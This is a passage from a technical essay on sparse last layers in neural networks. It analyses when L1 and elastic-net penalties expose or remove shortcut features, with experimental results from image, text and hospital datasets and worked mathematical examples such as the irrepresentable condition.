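λ_max = max_j |Σ_i h_j(x_i)·y_i| / (Nα).

From there λ falls through 100 values to λ_max/1000, each about 7% smaller than the one before. Each fit starts from the previous solution. Existing software was too slow to do this on a dataset as large as ImageNet, so Wong and colleagues wrote a solver for graphics processors. On 50,000 images with 2,048 features, their solver took 33 minutes, while glmnet, a widely used package, took nearly 13 hours. Their solver fit the full ImageNet path in about six hours.

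The path also ranks the features by when they enter. Those that enter while λ is still large improve the fit most relative to the penalty they add. In the examples that Wong and colleagues plotted, these early features looked closer to the object itself, but a shortcut that predicts the training labels well will also enter early.

To choose one layer from the path, they set aside 10% of the training data and applied the five-point rule, a threshold they describe as illustrative. The rule trades accuracy for readability and, like the L1 penalty, ignores whether a feature is legitimate. Suppose the best layer on Waterbirds scores 98% on held-out training data, and one deep feature tracks the background perfectly. A layer with only that feature would score 95%, which is within five points of the best, so the rule could select it. This would help someone looking for the shortcut, since it would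 be the only feature left to inspect, but it would be a bad result for anyone who planned to use the classifier.

### How much the sparse layer loses, and whether people can read it

On ImageNet, 20 to 30 deep features per class were enough to come close to the dense layer's accuracy. Wong and colleagues also tested each layer with only its k largest coefficients per class. Guessing would score about 50% on the text tasks below.

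| Task | k | Dense, all features | Dense, top k | Sparse, all features | Sparse, top k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 10 | 74.0% | 58.5% | 72.2% | 69.8% |
| Places-10 (ten kinds of scene) | 10 | 83.3% | 83.6% | 77.4% | 77.4% |
| Film review sentiment | 5 | 91.5% | 53.1% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Toxic comments | 5 | 83.3% | 55.4% | 82.5% | 82.3% |
| Severely toxic comments | 5 | 71.5% | 50.0% | 67.6% | 50.0% |
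| Insults | 5 | 72.7% | 50.0% | 77.1% | 75.8% |

Removing the top ten features left the dense ImageNet layer with 55.2% accuracy and the sparse one with 10.8%. The sentiment classifier's dense layer was a more extreme case, scoring 53.1% with only its top five features and 91.3% without them, so a developer who examined only those five would have learned almost nothing about how it worked.

The pattern has exceptions. On Places-10, the sparse layer lost 5.9 points, and the dense layer did about as well with only its top ten features as with all of them. The dense layer also scored 81.2% without those ten, which suggests that its features are highly redundant. For severely toxic comments, the sparse layer's top five features did no better than guessing, so interpreting that classifier requires looking at more than five.

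A short list of features is useful only if people can understand the features. For images, Wong and colleagues generated a picture that activates each feature as strongly as possible. They also used LIME, which fits a simple model to find the image regions that raise the activation. They then tested whether these pictures helped crowdworkers predict the model's behaviour. The workers saw five features that the model used for some class, with their coefficients, but weren't told the class. They had to choose which of three photographs the model would find most typical of that class. They chose correctly in 63% of tasks with the sparse layer and 36% with the dense one, compared with 33% expected from guessing. When the correct photograph showed a different class, the figures were 57% and 31%, so the workers weren't only guessing the class and picking a photograph of it.

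This experiment used an adversarially trained ResNet-50, whose features are easier to picture. Its sparse layer had about 39 features per class and 57.7% accuracy. The result may therefore not carry over to standard networks. Five features are also a larger share of the sparse layer's short list than of the dense layer's long one. This puts the dense layer at a disadvantage, but a developer with limited time could also inspect only a few of its features.

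### Identity words in a toxicity classifier

The procedure's clearest success at detecting shortcuts was with Toxic-BERT, a version of the language model BERT adapted to label online comments as toxic or non-toxic. Earlier researchers had shown that the model treated mentions of identity groups as evidence of toxicity, but to measure this they had to collect labels for the groups that comments mentioned.

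Wong and colleagues found the same dependence without those labels. For each deep feature, they estimated how much each word raised or lowered its activation on average over the validation set, and drew the 30 strongest words as a word cloud. In the sparse layer, words for nationalities, religions and sexual identities made up 27% of the clouds for features that indicated toxicity. They made up only 7.5% of the clouds for the dense layer's ten most heavily weighted features, so a person reading that layer could easily have missed the problem.

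Wong and colleagues then inspected Debiased-BERT, which other researchers had trained to correct this bias, and found that the debiasing had reversed the model's dependence on identity words instead of removing it. Identity words were now evidence against toxicity, and made up 43% of the word clouds for features that indicated a non-toxic comment. To test this, they added the word "christianity" to the end of toxic comments that the sparse model had labelled correctly. The prediction changed to non-toxic 74.4% of the time.

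The original Debiased-BERT, with its dense layer, classified 62.2% of the same edited comments as non-toxic. This is good evidence that the sparse layer revealed a problem in the original model, though the percentages exaggerate the effect. The three example comments in the paper had toxicity scores of 0.51 or 0.52 before the edit, just above the threshold of 0.5, and one fell only from 0.52 to 0.49. The 62.2% may also include comments that the original model already classified as non-toxic before the edit. Adding a neutral word to the same comments would give a baseline.

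### What annotators found in ImageNet

For ImageNet, Wong and colleagues asked people to describe the patterns, since photographs have no words to count. Most of what images of a single class have in common is unrelated to the feature being studied, so annotators saw images from two classes that both used the feature, such as marimbas and ice lollies. They were shown the three images from each class that most activated it. For 1,000 such pairs from the dense layer of a standard ResNet-50 and 1,000 from its sparse layer, annotators said whether the six images shared a pattern, described it, and judged whether it belonged to the object or to its surroundings. Patterns in the surroundings counted as spurious.

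Annotators identified a shared pattern in 20% more cases for the sparse model, but judged a smaller fraction of the detected patterns to be spurious. A favourable explanation could be that the sparse fit tends to keep features of the object. The smaller fraction could also mean that the sparse layer is less useful for finding the dense layer's shortcuts, because it lacks some of them. A difference in how easily people recognise objects and backgrounds would also affect the fraction.

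Asking whether a pattern is in the object or its surroundings is also only a rough test for shortcuts. Annotators most often described patterns of colour and shape, and an object's colour can be a shortcut if it matches the class only in the training photographs.

Wong and colleagues used the descriptions to edit images by hand. Adding a chain-link fence made the sparse model predict "ballplayer", and adding water made it predict "snorkel". For more than 30% of the sparse ImageNet model's mistakes, setting a single deep feature to zero corrected the prediction. In a follow-up with the adversarially trained network, annotators looked at images with such errors and saw the responsible feature in 71% of the images, compared with 17% for a randomly chosen feature.

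### Does the sparse layer describe the original network?

The objective doesn't include the original last layer. The new layer learns from the labels, so it is a second classifier built on the same features, and it may use them differently even if its accuracy is similar. On ImageNet, the dense layer is wrong on 26.0% of test images and the sparse one on 27.8%. If they were never wrong on the same image, they would disagree on about 54% of the test set. The true figure is surely much lower, but it can't be calculated from the accuracies alone.

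The editing experiments give mixed evidence. "Christianity" affected both versions of Debiased-BERT. The fences and water consistently changed the sparse ImageNet model's predictions, but changed the dense model's only in some cases.

The sparse layer can mislead a developer about the original network in two ways. It may rely on a shortcut that the original barely uses, which is easy to discover by running the same edit on the original. It may also drop a shortcut that the original does use, perhaps because another feature carries the same information. This second error is harder to catch because the developer doesn't know which shortcut to test. It is a real concern because the sparse ImageNet model has a lower share of spurious patterns.

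One solution is to deploy the sparse model itself, so that the features people have inspected are the ones in use. This lowers accuracy by about two points on ImageNet and six on Places-10. Another is to fit the sparse layer to the original network's scores instead of the labels and report how often the two agree. Even then, if two features carry the same information, a sparse layer could match the original's scores while using only one of them.

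### Can one deep feature mix core and shortcut signals?

Reading a feature as "feathers" or "water" assumes that it responds to only one of them. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, looked for exceptions in a ResNet-50 trained on the ISIC skin photographs, where coloured patches appear only on benign lesions. They used deep feature reweighting, which refits the last layer on data balanced across the groups. This set 96% of the coefficients to zero, and accuracy on malignant lesions without patches rose from 64.4% to 85.8%.

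They then examined maps of the image regions that activated individual features. Some features responded mainly to patches or image edges, and the refit had turned these off. Others responded only to the lesion. A third group responded to the lesion in images without a patch but to the patch when there was one, and the refitted layer kept some of these features.

A sparse penalty can make mixed features harder to correct. Suppose one deep feature equals c + s, where c is the core signal and s is the shortcut, and another equals s. A last layer can recover c by subtracting the second feature from the first, but the penalty then applies to two coefficients, whereas leaving the shortcut in requires only one. The switching features that Le and colleagues describe are even harder to correct. When a patch is present, such a feature carries little information about the lesion, and no choice of last-layer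 coefficients can restore the missing information.

Le and colleagues show only a handful of examples of these features, give no count, and warn that the maps may be inaccurate. Their accuracy figures do suggest that the patches still mattered after the refit. The new layer recognised 98.6% of malignant lesions with patches and 85.8% of those without. If it had kept treating patches as a sign of a benign lesion, it should have recognised fewer of the malignant lesions with patches. The patches on malignant images were added artificially, so the layer may have learned to recognise the editing.

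How much individual neurons mix core and spurious features seems to depend on the network. *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (2023) ranks neurons by how much they respond to the background and fits linear models to the ones that respond least. With ResNet-50, a model using the best 50 neurons had much better worst-group accuracy than one using all of them, and there was still some improvement with up to 260. With DINOv2, a more recent vision network, this selection made results worse, most likely because individual neurons were neither purely core nor purely spurious. Randomly rotating the feature space, which mixes the neurons together, also made much less difference for DINOv2 than for ResNet-50. In synthetic tasks, by contrast, *Complexity Matters* (2024) found that neurons separated into core and spurious groups.

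Several studies of language models in late 2026 were more optimistic about single neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". He estimates from a preliminary audit that about 90% of the poles in the model Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs. The last layer of InceptionV1, an early image classifier, had seemed almost unreadable, but the essay reports that 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret after improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data.

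*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic, examined what each neuron adds to a language model's output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that most neurons have a single function or one that far outweighs the others, although some are "genuinely polysemantic", with several unrelated meanings.

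Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a single function of a neuron. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reported that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that Cammarata's definition was too loose. The essay itself says that the percentage depends on the chosen thresholds, particularly for weak activations. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reported that Nanda also doubted that anyone could guarantee a complete account of what a neuron does. That matters for shortcuts because a neuron's rare second function might be the one that fails on a rare group.

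The 2026 results conflict less with those of Le and colleagues than they seem to. One neuron in the Anthropic study adds the word "John" in text about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and in text about who wrote the fourth Gospel. It has the same effect on the output each time, although the two triggers have nothing else in common. A deep feature that adds evidence for "waterbird" when it detects either a beak or a lake likewise has one effect and two triggers, and a developer looking for shortcuts needs to know about both. The features that switch from lesion to patch would also pass a test for responding to two concepts at once, because they respond mainly to one at a time.

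Cammarata's explanation for neurons with several meanings gives a reason to expect this kind of mixing. In this explanation, a neuron also starts responding to things related to its main job during training. If 95% of the waterbirds in the training set are over water, waterbirds and water are closely related in that data. So a neuron can have one main job in Cammarata's sense and still mix a core feature with a shortcut.

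With group labels, a developer can test a feature by comparing its average activation for each kind of bird on each background. If the average changes with the background for the same kind of bird, and with the kind of bird on the same background, the feature is mixed, whatever its pictures look like.

We would still need a short list of neurons even if every neuron were perfectly readable. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a language model needs for each token (a word or piece of a word) to keep its loss within 2.9% of normal. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest, even though the share of neurons needed fell.

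### Sparse layers over named concepts

Developers can also replace unclear features with named concepts, such as "webbed feet" or "lake". A concept bottleneck model puts a layer of these concepts between the feature extractor and the last layer. If the names are accurate, a developer can read the last layer directly and remove a suspected shortcut by setting its coefficients to zero. Several models from 2026 use sparse last layers in this way, with some changes to the original procedure.

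*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) uses the same solver on standardised concept scores, also with α = 0.99, but chooses λ to reach a target sparsity. This fixes how much a person has to read and lets the accuracy vary. The five-point rule instead limits the loss of accuracy and lets the number of features vary. A sparsity target is better for comparing models, because a model that uses more concepts can score higher without its concepts being any better. *Clarity* (2026) describes two alternatives to the L1 penalty, penalising the number of non-zero coefficients directly or learning a random on-off switch for each coefficient.

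A concept's score may not measure what the concept's name describes. A linear layer with enough random directions in feature space can recover most of the information in the deep features, so a model can be accurate even when its concepts are meaningless. In one experiment, *Concept Flow Models* (2026) uses purely random concepts on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, to check that an elastic net can have much the same effect as a direct limit on the number of concepts. Its main experiments use the direct limit for exact control, but it recommends the elastic net in practice when there are many concepts.

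*CI-CBM* (2026) comes closest to testing whether sparsity helps with features that are reliable only in training. Its model learns new classes in stages. For earlier classes, it trains on artificial concept scores but is tested on real ones. A dense last layer did slightly worse than a sparse one on both image datasets in the experiment. The paper's explanation is that a dense layer may overfit to peculiarities of the artificial scores, while a sparse layer has less opportunity to do so because it relies on fewer concepts per class.

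## When an L1 penalty removes a shortcut and when it keeps it

Whether a sparse last layer drops a shortcut depends on how the shortcut correlates with the label and with the core features. Examples with two or three features are enough to show this. In each of them, the features have mean zero and variance one, training data are unlimited, and the fit minimises

½·(mean squared error) + λ·Σ_j |b_j|.

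With this loss, the gradient for a feature is, up to sign, the covariance between the feature and the residual, the part of the label the fit doesn't explain. A coefficient stays at zero as long as the absolute value of this covariance is at most λ.

### A shortcut that predicts better than the core feature

Consider again a core feature that agrees with a ±1 label in 90% of images and a shortcut that agrees in 95%, and suppose that their errors are independent. Their correlations with the label are 0.8 and 0.9, and their correlation with each other is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. While both coefficients are positive, the L1 fit satisfies

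b_core + 0.72·b_shortcut = 0.8 − λ,
0.72·b_core + b_shortcut = 0.9 − λ,

which gives b_core = 0.316 − 0.581λ and b_shortcut = 0.673 − 0.581λ. Both coefficients fall at the same rate, so the smaller one reaches zero first, at λ = 0.54. Between there and λ = 0.90, only the shortcut survives.

If the shortcut agrees with the label in only 85% of images, the same calculation shows that the L1 penalty keeps only the core feature from λ = 0.57 to 0.80.

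| λ | Core, with a 95% shortcut | 95% shortcut | Core, with an 85% shortcut | 85% shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

With two features like these, L1 keeps whichever predicts the training labels better. A developer who has reason to think the shortcut is the weaker predictor can expect a large enough λ to remove it, but shortcuts that cause trouble are often strong predictors.

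In the 95% case, the penalty does not change the predicted classes. Both features take only the values +1 and −1, so the one with the larger coefficient decides every prediction, and the unpenalised fit already follows the shortcut on every image. The penalty can do harm when there are more core features. Three core features like this one, with independent errors, could together outweigh the shortcut in the unpenalised fit, but an L1 fit with λ between 0.54 and 0.90 would drop all three.

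### A shortcut that copies the core feature

Now suppose the shortcut is a noisy copy of the core feature. The two have a correlation of 0.9, and the noise is unrelated to the label. The core feature's correlation with the label is still 0.8, so the shortcut's is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Unlike the 95% shortcut above, this one adds no information about the label once the core feature is known.

The L1 fit gives the core feature a coefficient of 0.8 − λ. The covariance between the shortcut and the residual is then

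0.72 − 0.9·(0.8 − λ) = 0.9λ,

which is always smaller than λ. The shortcut's coefficient is therefore zero at every λ above zero.

Ridge regression does worse here. Without a penalty, the core feature's coefficient is 0.80 and the shortcut's is 0. With the penalty (λ/2)·Σ b_j² and λ = 0.1, they become 0.58 and 0.18. Splitting weight between two similar features gives a smaller sum of squares than putting it all on one, so ridge moves some of the weight onto the shortcut. As λ increases, the shortcut's coefficient rises to a peak of 0.25 near λ = 0.44, then falls.

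Bombari and Mondelli (2025) proved in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* that ridge has this effect with many features too. In their model, the label depends only on the core features and noise, and the shortcut features correlate with the core ones. They measured reliance on the shortcut by replacing the core part of each input with that of an unrelated input, then computing the covariance between the model's output and the original label. In the two-feature example at λ = 0.1, this covariance is 0.18 × 0.72, or about 0.13.

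The expected reliance on the shortcut is zero without a penalty but generally nonzero with a ridge penalty. The λ with the lowest error on data like the training data lies in a range where reliance still increases with λ. Tuning λ on ordinary held-out data therefore selects a model that relies on the shortcut, because that reliance improves the score. Scarce data have a similar effect to a stronger penalty. Bombari and Mondelli's formula replaces λ with an effective penalty that is always larger than λ and grows as the number of examples falls.

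### A shortcut that replaces several core features

L1 does badly when one shortcut can do the work of several core features. Let the label be a number, u1 + u2, where u1 and u2 are uncorrelated core features, and let the shortcut be (u1 + u2)/√2. The division by √2 gives it a variance of one. Either the core pair or the shortcut can predict the label perfectly, at different costs:

- the core pair needs coefficients of 1 and 1, so the sum of absolute values is 2;
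- the shortcut needs a single coefficient of √2, so the sum is 1.41.

The L1 fit uses only the shortcut for every λ above zero until 1.41, where all the coefficients become zero. If the shortcut is later no longer correlated with the core features, the mean squared error is about 4 for a small λ. Always predicting zero would give an error of 2.

A weak ridge penalty puts a weight of about 0.5 on each core feature and 0.71 on the shortcut. When the link breaks, the model's error is only about 1. Neither penalty is safer in general, because ridge put weight on a useless copy that L1 would have dropped, but here it keeps the core features that L1 drops.

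This could easily happen in practice. For example, a clinic might mark some scans as urgent based on several signs of disease. The urgency mark would then summarise those signs in a single variable, and using it would incur a smaller L1 penalty than using the signs themselves.

### The irrepresentable condition

Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, gave a general rule that covers both the noisy copy and the summary. They assume that the label is a linear combination of some relevant features plus noise, and ask when the lasso gives all the other features a coefficient of zero. The answer is the *irrepresentable condition*. For a single irrelevant feature, it is

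|C₂₁ · C₁₁⁻¹ · sign(β)| < 1,

where C₁₁ contains the correlations among the relevant features, C₂₁ contains their correlations with the irrelevant one, and sign(β) lists the signs of the relevant features' true coefficients. In other words, regress the irrelevant feature on the relevant ones, reverse the sign of each resulting coefficient whose feature has a negative effect on the label, and add them up. The lasso can drop the irrelevant feature if the sum lies between −1 and 1.

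The condition arises because the penalty shrinks the relevant coefficients by λ·C₁₁⁻¹·sign(β), which leaves part of their effect on the label in the residual. The irrelevant feature's covariance with that part is λ times the sum in the condition. If the sum is greater than 1 in absolute value, the covariance exceeds λ in absolute value, and the feature enters the model and compensates for the shrinkage.

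For the noisy copy, the sum is 0.9, so L1 removes it. For the summary of two core features, the sum is 1/√2 + 1/√2 = 1.41, so L1 keeps it. The penalty strength λ cancels out of the comparison, so tuning it won't fix a violation, and more data won't either. According to *The sparsity and bias of the Lasso selection in high-dimensional linear regression* (2008), the condition is necessary and sufficient for putting the zeros in the right places when the data contain no noise.

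Zhao and Yu tested this with 1,000 examples and an irrelevant third feature, made by adding two-thirds of each relevant feature and some noise. When the relevant coefficients were 2 and 3, the two weights of two-thirds had the same sign and summed to 4/3. The lasso selected the irrelevant feature first and never returned it to zero. When the coefficients were −2 and 3, the weights took opposite signs and cancelled, and the lasso could drop the feature. The correlations between the features were the same in both cases, so those correlations alone don't determine the outcome.

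With a single relevant feature, the condition holds unless the irrelevant feature is a perfect copy of the relevant one. It gets harder to satisfy as the number of features grows. Zhao and Yu generated random correlation matrices and counted how many satisfied it.

| Number of features | Condition holds when 1/8 are relevant | Condition holds when 1/2 are relevant |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 33.8% |
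| 32 | 83.1% | 1.3% |
| 256 | 19.5% | 0% |

The correlations among a network's deep features aren't random, so these percentages don't carry over directly. But a ResNet-50 has 2,048 deep features, many of them related, so it would be optimistic to assume the condition holds.

To deal with violations, *Quasi-Likelihood and/or Robust Estimation in High Dimensions* (2012) recommends setting small coefficients to zero and refitting, or using the adaptive lasso, which penalises a feature more heavily if its coefficient in an initial fit was small. Both need weaker conditions than the plain lasso. In Zhao and Yu's three-feature example, the irrelevant feature's coefficient in an unpenalised fit approaches zero as the data grow, so a simple cut-off would eventually remove it.

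None of this helps against the 95% shortcut, whose unpenalised coefficient is 0.67. The core feature in that example is wrong 10% of the time, so the shortcut adds information about the training labels and is relevant in the theory's sense. By statistical standards, the lasso is working correctly when it keeps the shortcut. We can use the irrepresentable condition to predict whether L1 will drop features that have a coefficient of zero in the best linear predictor, but shortcuts often fall outside that group.

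### How feature scale changes the outcome

All three examples depend on giving every feature a variance of one. Since a feature multiplied by k incurs only 1/k of the penalty, modest changes of scale are enough to reverse each result:

- **The 95% shortcut.** Halve its scale, and the core feature becomes the only survivor from λ = 0.25 to 0.80.
- **The noisy copy.** Enlarge it by 20%, and its covariance with the residual (0.9λ in the original units) exceeds the reduced penalty of 0.83λ. The shortcut now enters the model before the core feature does and keeps a non-zero coefficient at every smaller λ above zero.
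- **The summary of two core features.** Shrink it to less than 0.71 of its size, and the core pair becomes cheaper.

Standardising prevents accidents of this kind, but it is only one way to scale features. Larsson and Wallin (2025), in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, fitted the lasso to four real datasets after standardising the features, and again after dividing each feature by its largest absolute value. The two fits often selected different features. In a dataset of chemical compounds called triazines, the five features with the largest coefficients after standardising all had coefficients of zero in the other fit.

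They also found that standardising puts rare features at a disadvantage. Take a feature that is either present or absent, and let q be the share of examples that have it. If the features are uncorrelated and there is no noise, the quantity that the lasso compares with its threshold is proportional to

(true effect) × √(q(1 − q)).

The standard deviation of a binary feature is 0.5 if it is present in half the examples and about 0.1 if it is present in 1% of them. A hospital tag that appears on 1% of X-rays would therefore need about five times the effect of a tag that appears on half of them to keep a nonzero coefficient under the same λ. This helps remove rare shortcuts, but it can also remove rare signs of disease. For the lasso, dividing features by their variance instead of their standard deviation removes this dependence on frequency but makes the estimates noisier. In Larsson and Wallin's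 analysis, no choice of scale removes it for the elastic net, which Wong and colleagues use, so the penalty weights have to change instead.

Based on a large simulation study, Freijeiro-González, Febrero-Bande and González-Manteiga (2025) warn in *Guidelines for LASSO and derivatives use under different dependence and scale structures* that standardising correlated features can disrupt the dependence between them and lead the lasso to select the wrong ones. No scale is neutral, since any choice amounts to a prior judgement about which features to penalise less. Someone who knows about the causes of the label can make that judgement deliberately.

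### Five penalties compared

Hong and colleagues directly test how several penalties affect shortcuts. They divide the inputs of a linear model into three kinds. *Known concepts* are core features that experts have named, such as a beak. *Unknown concepts* are core features that nobody has named but that a pretrained network may supply. *Shortcuts* come from the same network, mixed in with the unknown concepts, so nobody can delete them beforehand. The researchers aim to recover the true coefficients of both kinds of concept and give every shortcut a coefficient of zero.

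Write b_c for the coefficients of the known concepts and b_us for all the others. The five penalties are:

- **L1:** the sum of the absolute values in b_us.
- **L2:** the sum of the squares in b_us.
- **EYE** (expert yielded estimates): ‖b_us‖₁ + √(‖b_us‖₁² + ‖b_c‖₂²), which favours a sparse b_us and a dense b_c. Here ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values and ‖·‖₂² the sum of squares.
- **Causal regularisation:** a ridge penalty that weights each squared coefficient by 1 divided by the probability that the feature causes the label.
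- **Causal effect regularisation:** the same with 1 divided by the feature's estimated effect on the label.

L1 and L2 leave the known concepts unpenalised. The experiments omit causal regularisation because it resembles causal effect regularisation.

In the synthetic tests, the label is

Y = 4C₁ − ½C₂ + U₁ + 2U₂,

where C₁ and C₂ are known concepts, U₁ and U₂ are unknown ones, and all four are independent with variance one. Hong and colleagues add one shortcut at a time, and replace it with random noise in the test data. The right-hand column below applies the irrepresentable condition to each shortcut after standardising it, counting only the unknown concepts because the known ones carry no L1 penalty.

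| Shortcut | Reported result | Irrepresentable sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5C₁ − 0.5C₂ (known concepts only) | Every penalty removes it | 0 |
| −0.5C₂ + U₁ + 2U₂ (mostly unknown concepts) | Only causal effect regularisation removes it | 1.31 |
| Y + noise (a noisy copy of the label) | Only causal effect regularisation removes it | 0.64 |

The condition explains the first two rows. A shortcut made from known concepts can't reduce the penalty, because those concepts are already unpenalized. A shortcut that combines the unknown concepts has a penalty of 2.29, compared with 3 for U₁ and U₂ together, so the L1 fit puts all the weight on the shortcut.

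It is unclear why L1 kept the noisy copy of the label. The four concepts predict Y exactly and the sum is below 1, so a fully optimised L1 fit should drop the shortcut. Training may have stopped before the fit converged. The penalty strength was only 0.001 and the shortcut's correlation with the label is 0.98, so gradient descent would learn the shortcut early and might take a long time to unlearn it. The labels in the experiment may also have contained noise that the shortcut shared. The shortcut would then add information that no concept has, like the 95% shortcut above, which would explain why L1 kept it.

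Hong and colleagues removed a shortcut with causal effect regularisation, but they had set its effect to 0.001 by hand and every other feature's effect to 1, so the shortcut's penalty was 1,000 times larger. Their result shows only that a penalty can remove a shortcut that somebody has already identified.

Another experiment varies how strongly the shortcut correlates with an unknown concept. Training error is close to zero throughout, and the mean squared errors on the test data are as follows.

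| Correlation with the unknown concept | No penalty | L1 | L2 | EYE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.04 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.06 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 1.57 |
| 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.00 | 1.02 | 2.80 |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 1.32 | 4.30 |
| 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 1.48 | 5.89 |

Hong and colleagues conclude that regularisation becomes much less effective as this correlation rises. That fairly describes L2 and EYE, but L1 works perfectly up to a correlation of 0.33 and then abruptly stops helping, as we would expect from a threshold rule like the irrepresentable condition.

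### Results on images, text and hospital records

For Colored-MNIST, Hong and colleagues coloured handwritten digits so that the colour matched the label (0–4 or 5–9) in the training data and the opposite label in the test data. Raising the penalty from 0.001 to 0.1 improved the AUC by nearly 0.9. The AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so at the lower penalty the classifier must have been following the colour almost all the time.

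MultiNLI is a collection of sentence pairs in which the second sentence either follows from the first or contradicts it. The shortcut was negation words, which the researchers tied to contradiction in the training data and to entailment in the test data. L1 penalties above 0.01 reduced reliance on negation but also made the predictions worse.

The weights help explain the difference. On both datasets, L1, L2 and EYE pushed the weights of the unknown concepts towards zero, while the weights of the shortcuts still varied. On Colored-MNIST, the model could still recognise the digits from the known concepts alone. Those concepts came from a separate network that the researchers had trained on data with random colours, a resource most developers don't have. On MultiNLI, the model also needed the unknown concepts that the penalty had suppressed.

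In the last dataset, hospital records from MIMIC, the task was to predict how long patients stay in intensive care. The shortcuts were ten artificial variables derived from the length of stay itself, and the penalties were not very effective at removing them. This test provides little evidence about known and unknown concepts because the researchers had no pretrained model for extracting concepts from these records. They instead counted a variable as known if its correlation with the length of stay was above 0.1, and a correlation doesn't show that the variable is a cause.

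The penalties were less effective in a network with more than one layer. Using the synthetic data, Hong and colleagues applied them to the weights of a ten-unit first layer. Even the shortcut made from known concepts, which every penalty had removed from the linear model, still affected the output. Hong and colleagues suggest that depth reduces the effect of regularisation. The rescaling of weights between layers that GRIP2 guards against could also contribute.

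### Two claims that need correcting

L1 and L2 penalties can both make a shortcut's coefficient larger than it would be without a penalty. Hong and colleagues prove this for L1 using a shortcut that exactly duplicates a core feature. They state that L2 cannot have this effect, but in the noisy-copy example, ridge (L2) raises the shortcut's coefficient from 0 to 0.18. They also state that EYE can increase the coefficient and that the causal penalties cannot.

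The error is in the last step of the proof. Ridge shrinks the coefficient vector along certain perpendicular directions, and the proof treats each direction as if it were a single feature. For the noisy copy, one direction is the sum of the two features and the other is their difference. The unpenalised coefficients are

(0.8, 0) = 0.4·(1, 1) + 0.4·(1, −1).

At λ = 0.1, ridge multiplies the (1, 1) part by 0.95 and the (1, −1) part by 0.5, which gives

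0.38·(1, 1) + 0.20·(1, −1) = (0.58, 0.18).

Both parts have shrunk, but the shortcut's coefficient has grown. Ridge guarantees only that the sum of squares of all the penalised coefficients will not increase. The test errors in the table above also fit this correction, since L2 does worse than no penalty at correlations of 0.15 and above. They are weaker evidence, because zero training error with a large test error suggests that the inputs were almost perfectly redundant. If so, there is no single unpenalised fit to compare with.

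The other claim concerns when L1 succeeds. Take one known concept C, one unknown concept U and a shortcut S = δc·C + δu·U, where δc, δu and the true coefficients of C and U are all positive. A fit can give the shortcut a small coefficient t without changing its predictions if it lowers the coefficient of C by δc·t and that of U by δu·t. The sum of absolute values then changes by

t·(1 − δc − δu) if the penalty covers all three coefficients, or
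t·(1 − δu) if it leaves out the known concept.

The shortcut's coefficient stays at zero if this change is positive. If the change is zero, the L1 penalty is the same with or without the shortcut. So the condition is δc + δu ≤ 1 if every coefficient is penalized, and δu ≤ 1 if the known concept is exempt. Hong and colleagues give δc + δu ≤ 1 because their proof includes the known concept in the penalty, although their definition of the L1 penalty leaves it out.

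They then argue that standardising every variable makes δc + δu equal to 1 and so satisfies the condition. But standardising fixes the shortcut's variance. If C and U have correlation ρ, that means

δc² + δu² + 2ρ·δc·δu = 1, and therefore (δc + δu)² = 1 + 2(1 − ρ)·δc·δu.

Unless C and U are perfectly correlated, the right-hand side is greater than 1, and so is δc + δu. For example, if the concepts are uncorrelated, δc = 0.6 and δu = 0.8 satisfy δc² + δu² = 1, but δc + δu = 1.4. So standardising ensures that the stated condition fails in this setting.

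The practical advice still holds, but in fewer cases. When the known concept is exempt from the penalty, only δu has to be at most 1, and standardising ensures this if C and U are uncorrelated or positively correlated. Standardising is no longer enough with two unknown concepts. The shortcut made mostly from U₁ and U₂ still had a sum of 1.31 after standardising.

### Evidence from deep networks

These calculations hold the features fixed, as in a last-layer fit. When training also changes the features, the evidence on L1 is more limited, and most of it comes from comparisons with other methods.

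*Elastic Representation* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the elastic net to a network's deep features. It arranges the feature vectors of the training images in a matrix and penalises both the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values, and the squared Frobenius norm, which is the sum of their squares. Penalising the nuclear norm alone can, like the lasso, favour one of several correlated features and neglect the others. In one example, a network trained this way emphasised a waterbird's head and somewhat overlooked its wing, so it might fail on a photograph where the head is hidden. Adding the Frobenius penalty made the network emphasise both evenly.

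A simple test of the idea used a linear model in which the two norms reduce to ordinary L1 and L2 penalties. The model was trained on three environments and tested on a fourth.

| Penalty | Error, familiar environments | Error, new environment | Core coefficients at zero | Shortcut coefficients at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.3 | 63.9 | not reported | not reported |
| L1 | 3.3 | 12.8 | 49% | 68% |
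| L2 | 3.6 | 13.6 | not reported | not reported |
| L1 and L2 | 3.2 | 11.8 | 35% | 56% |

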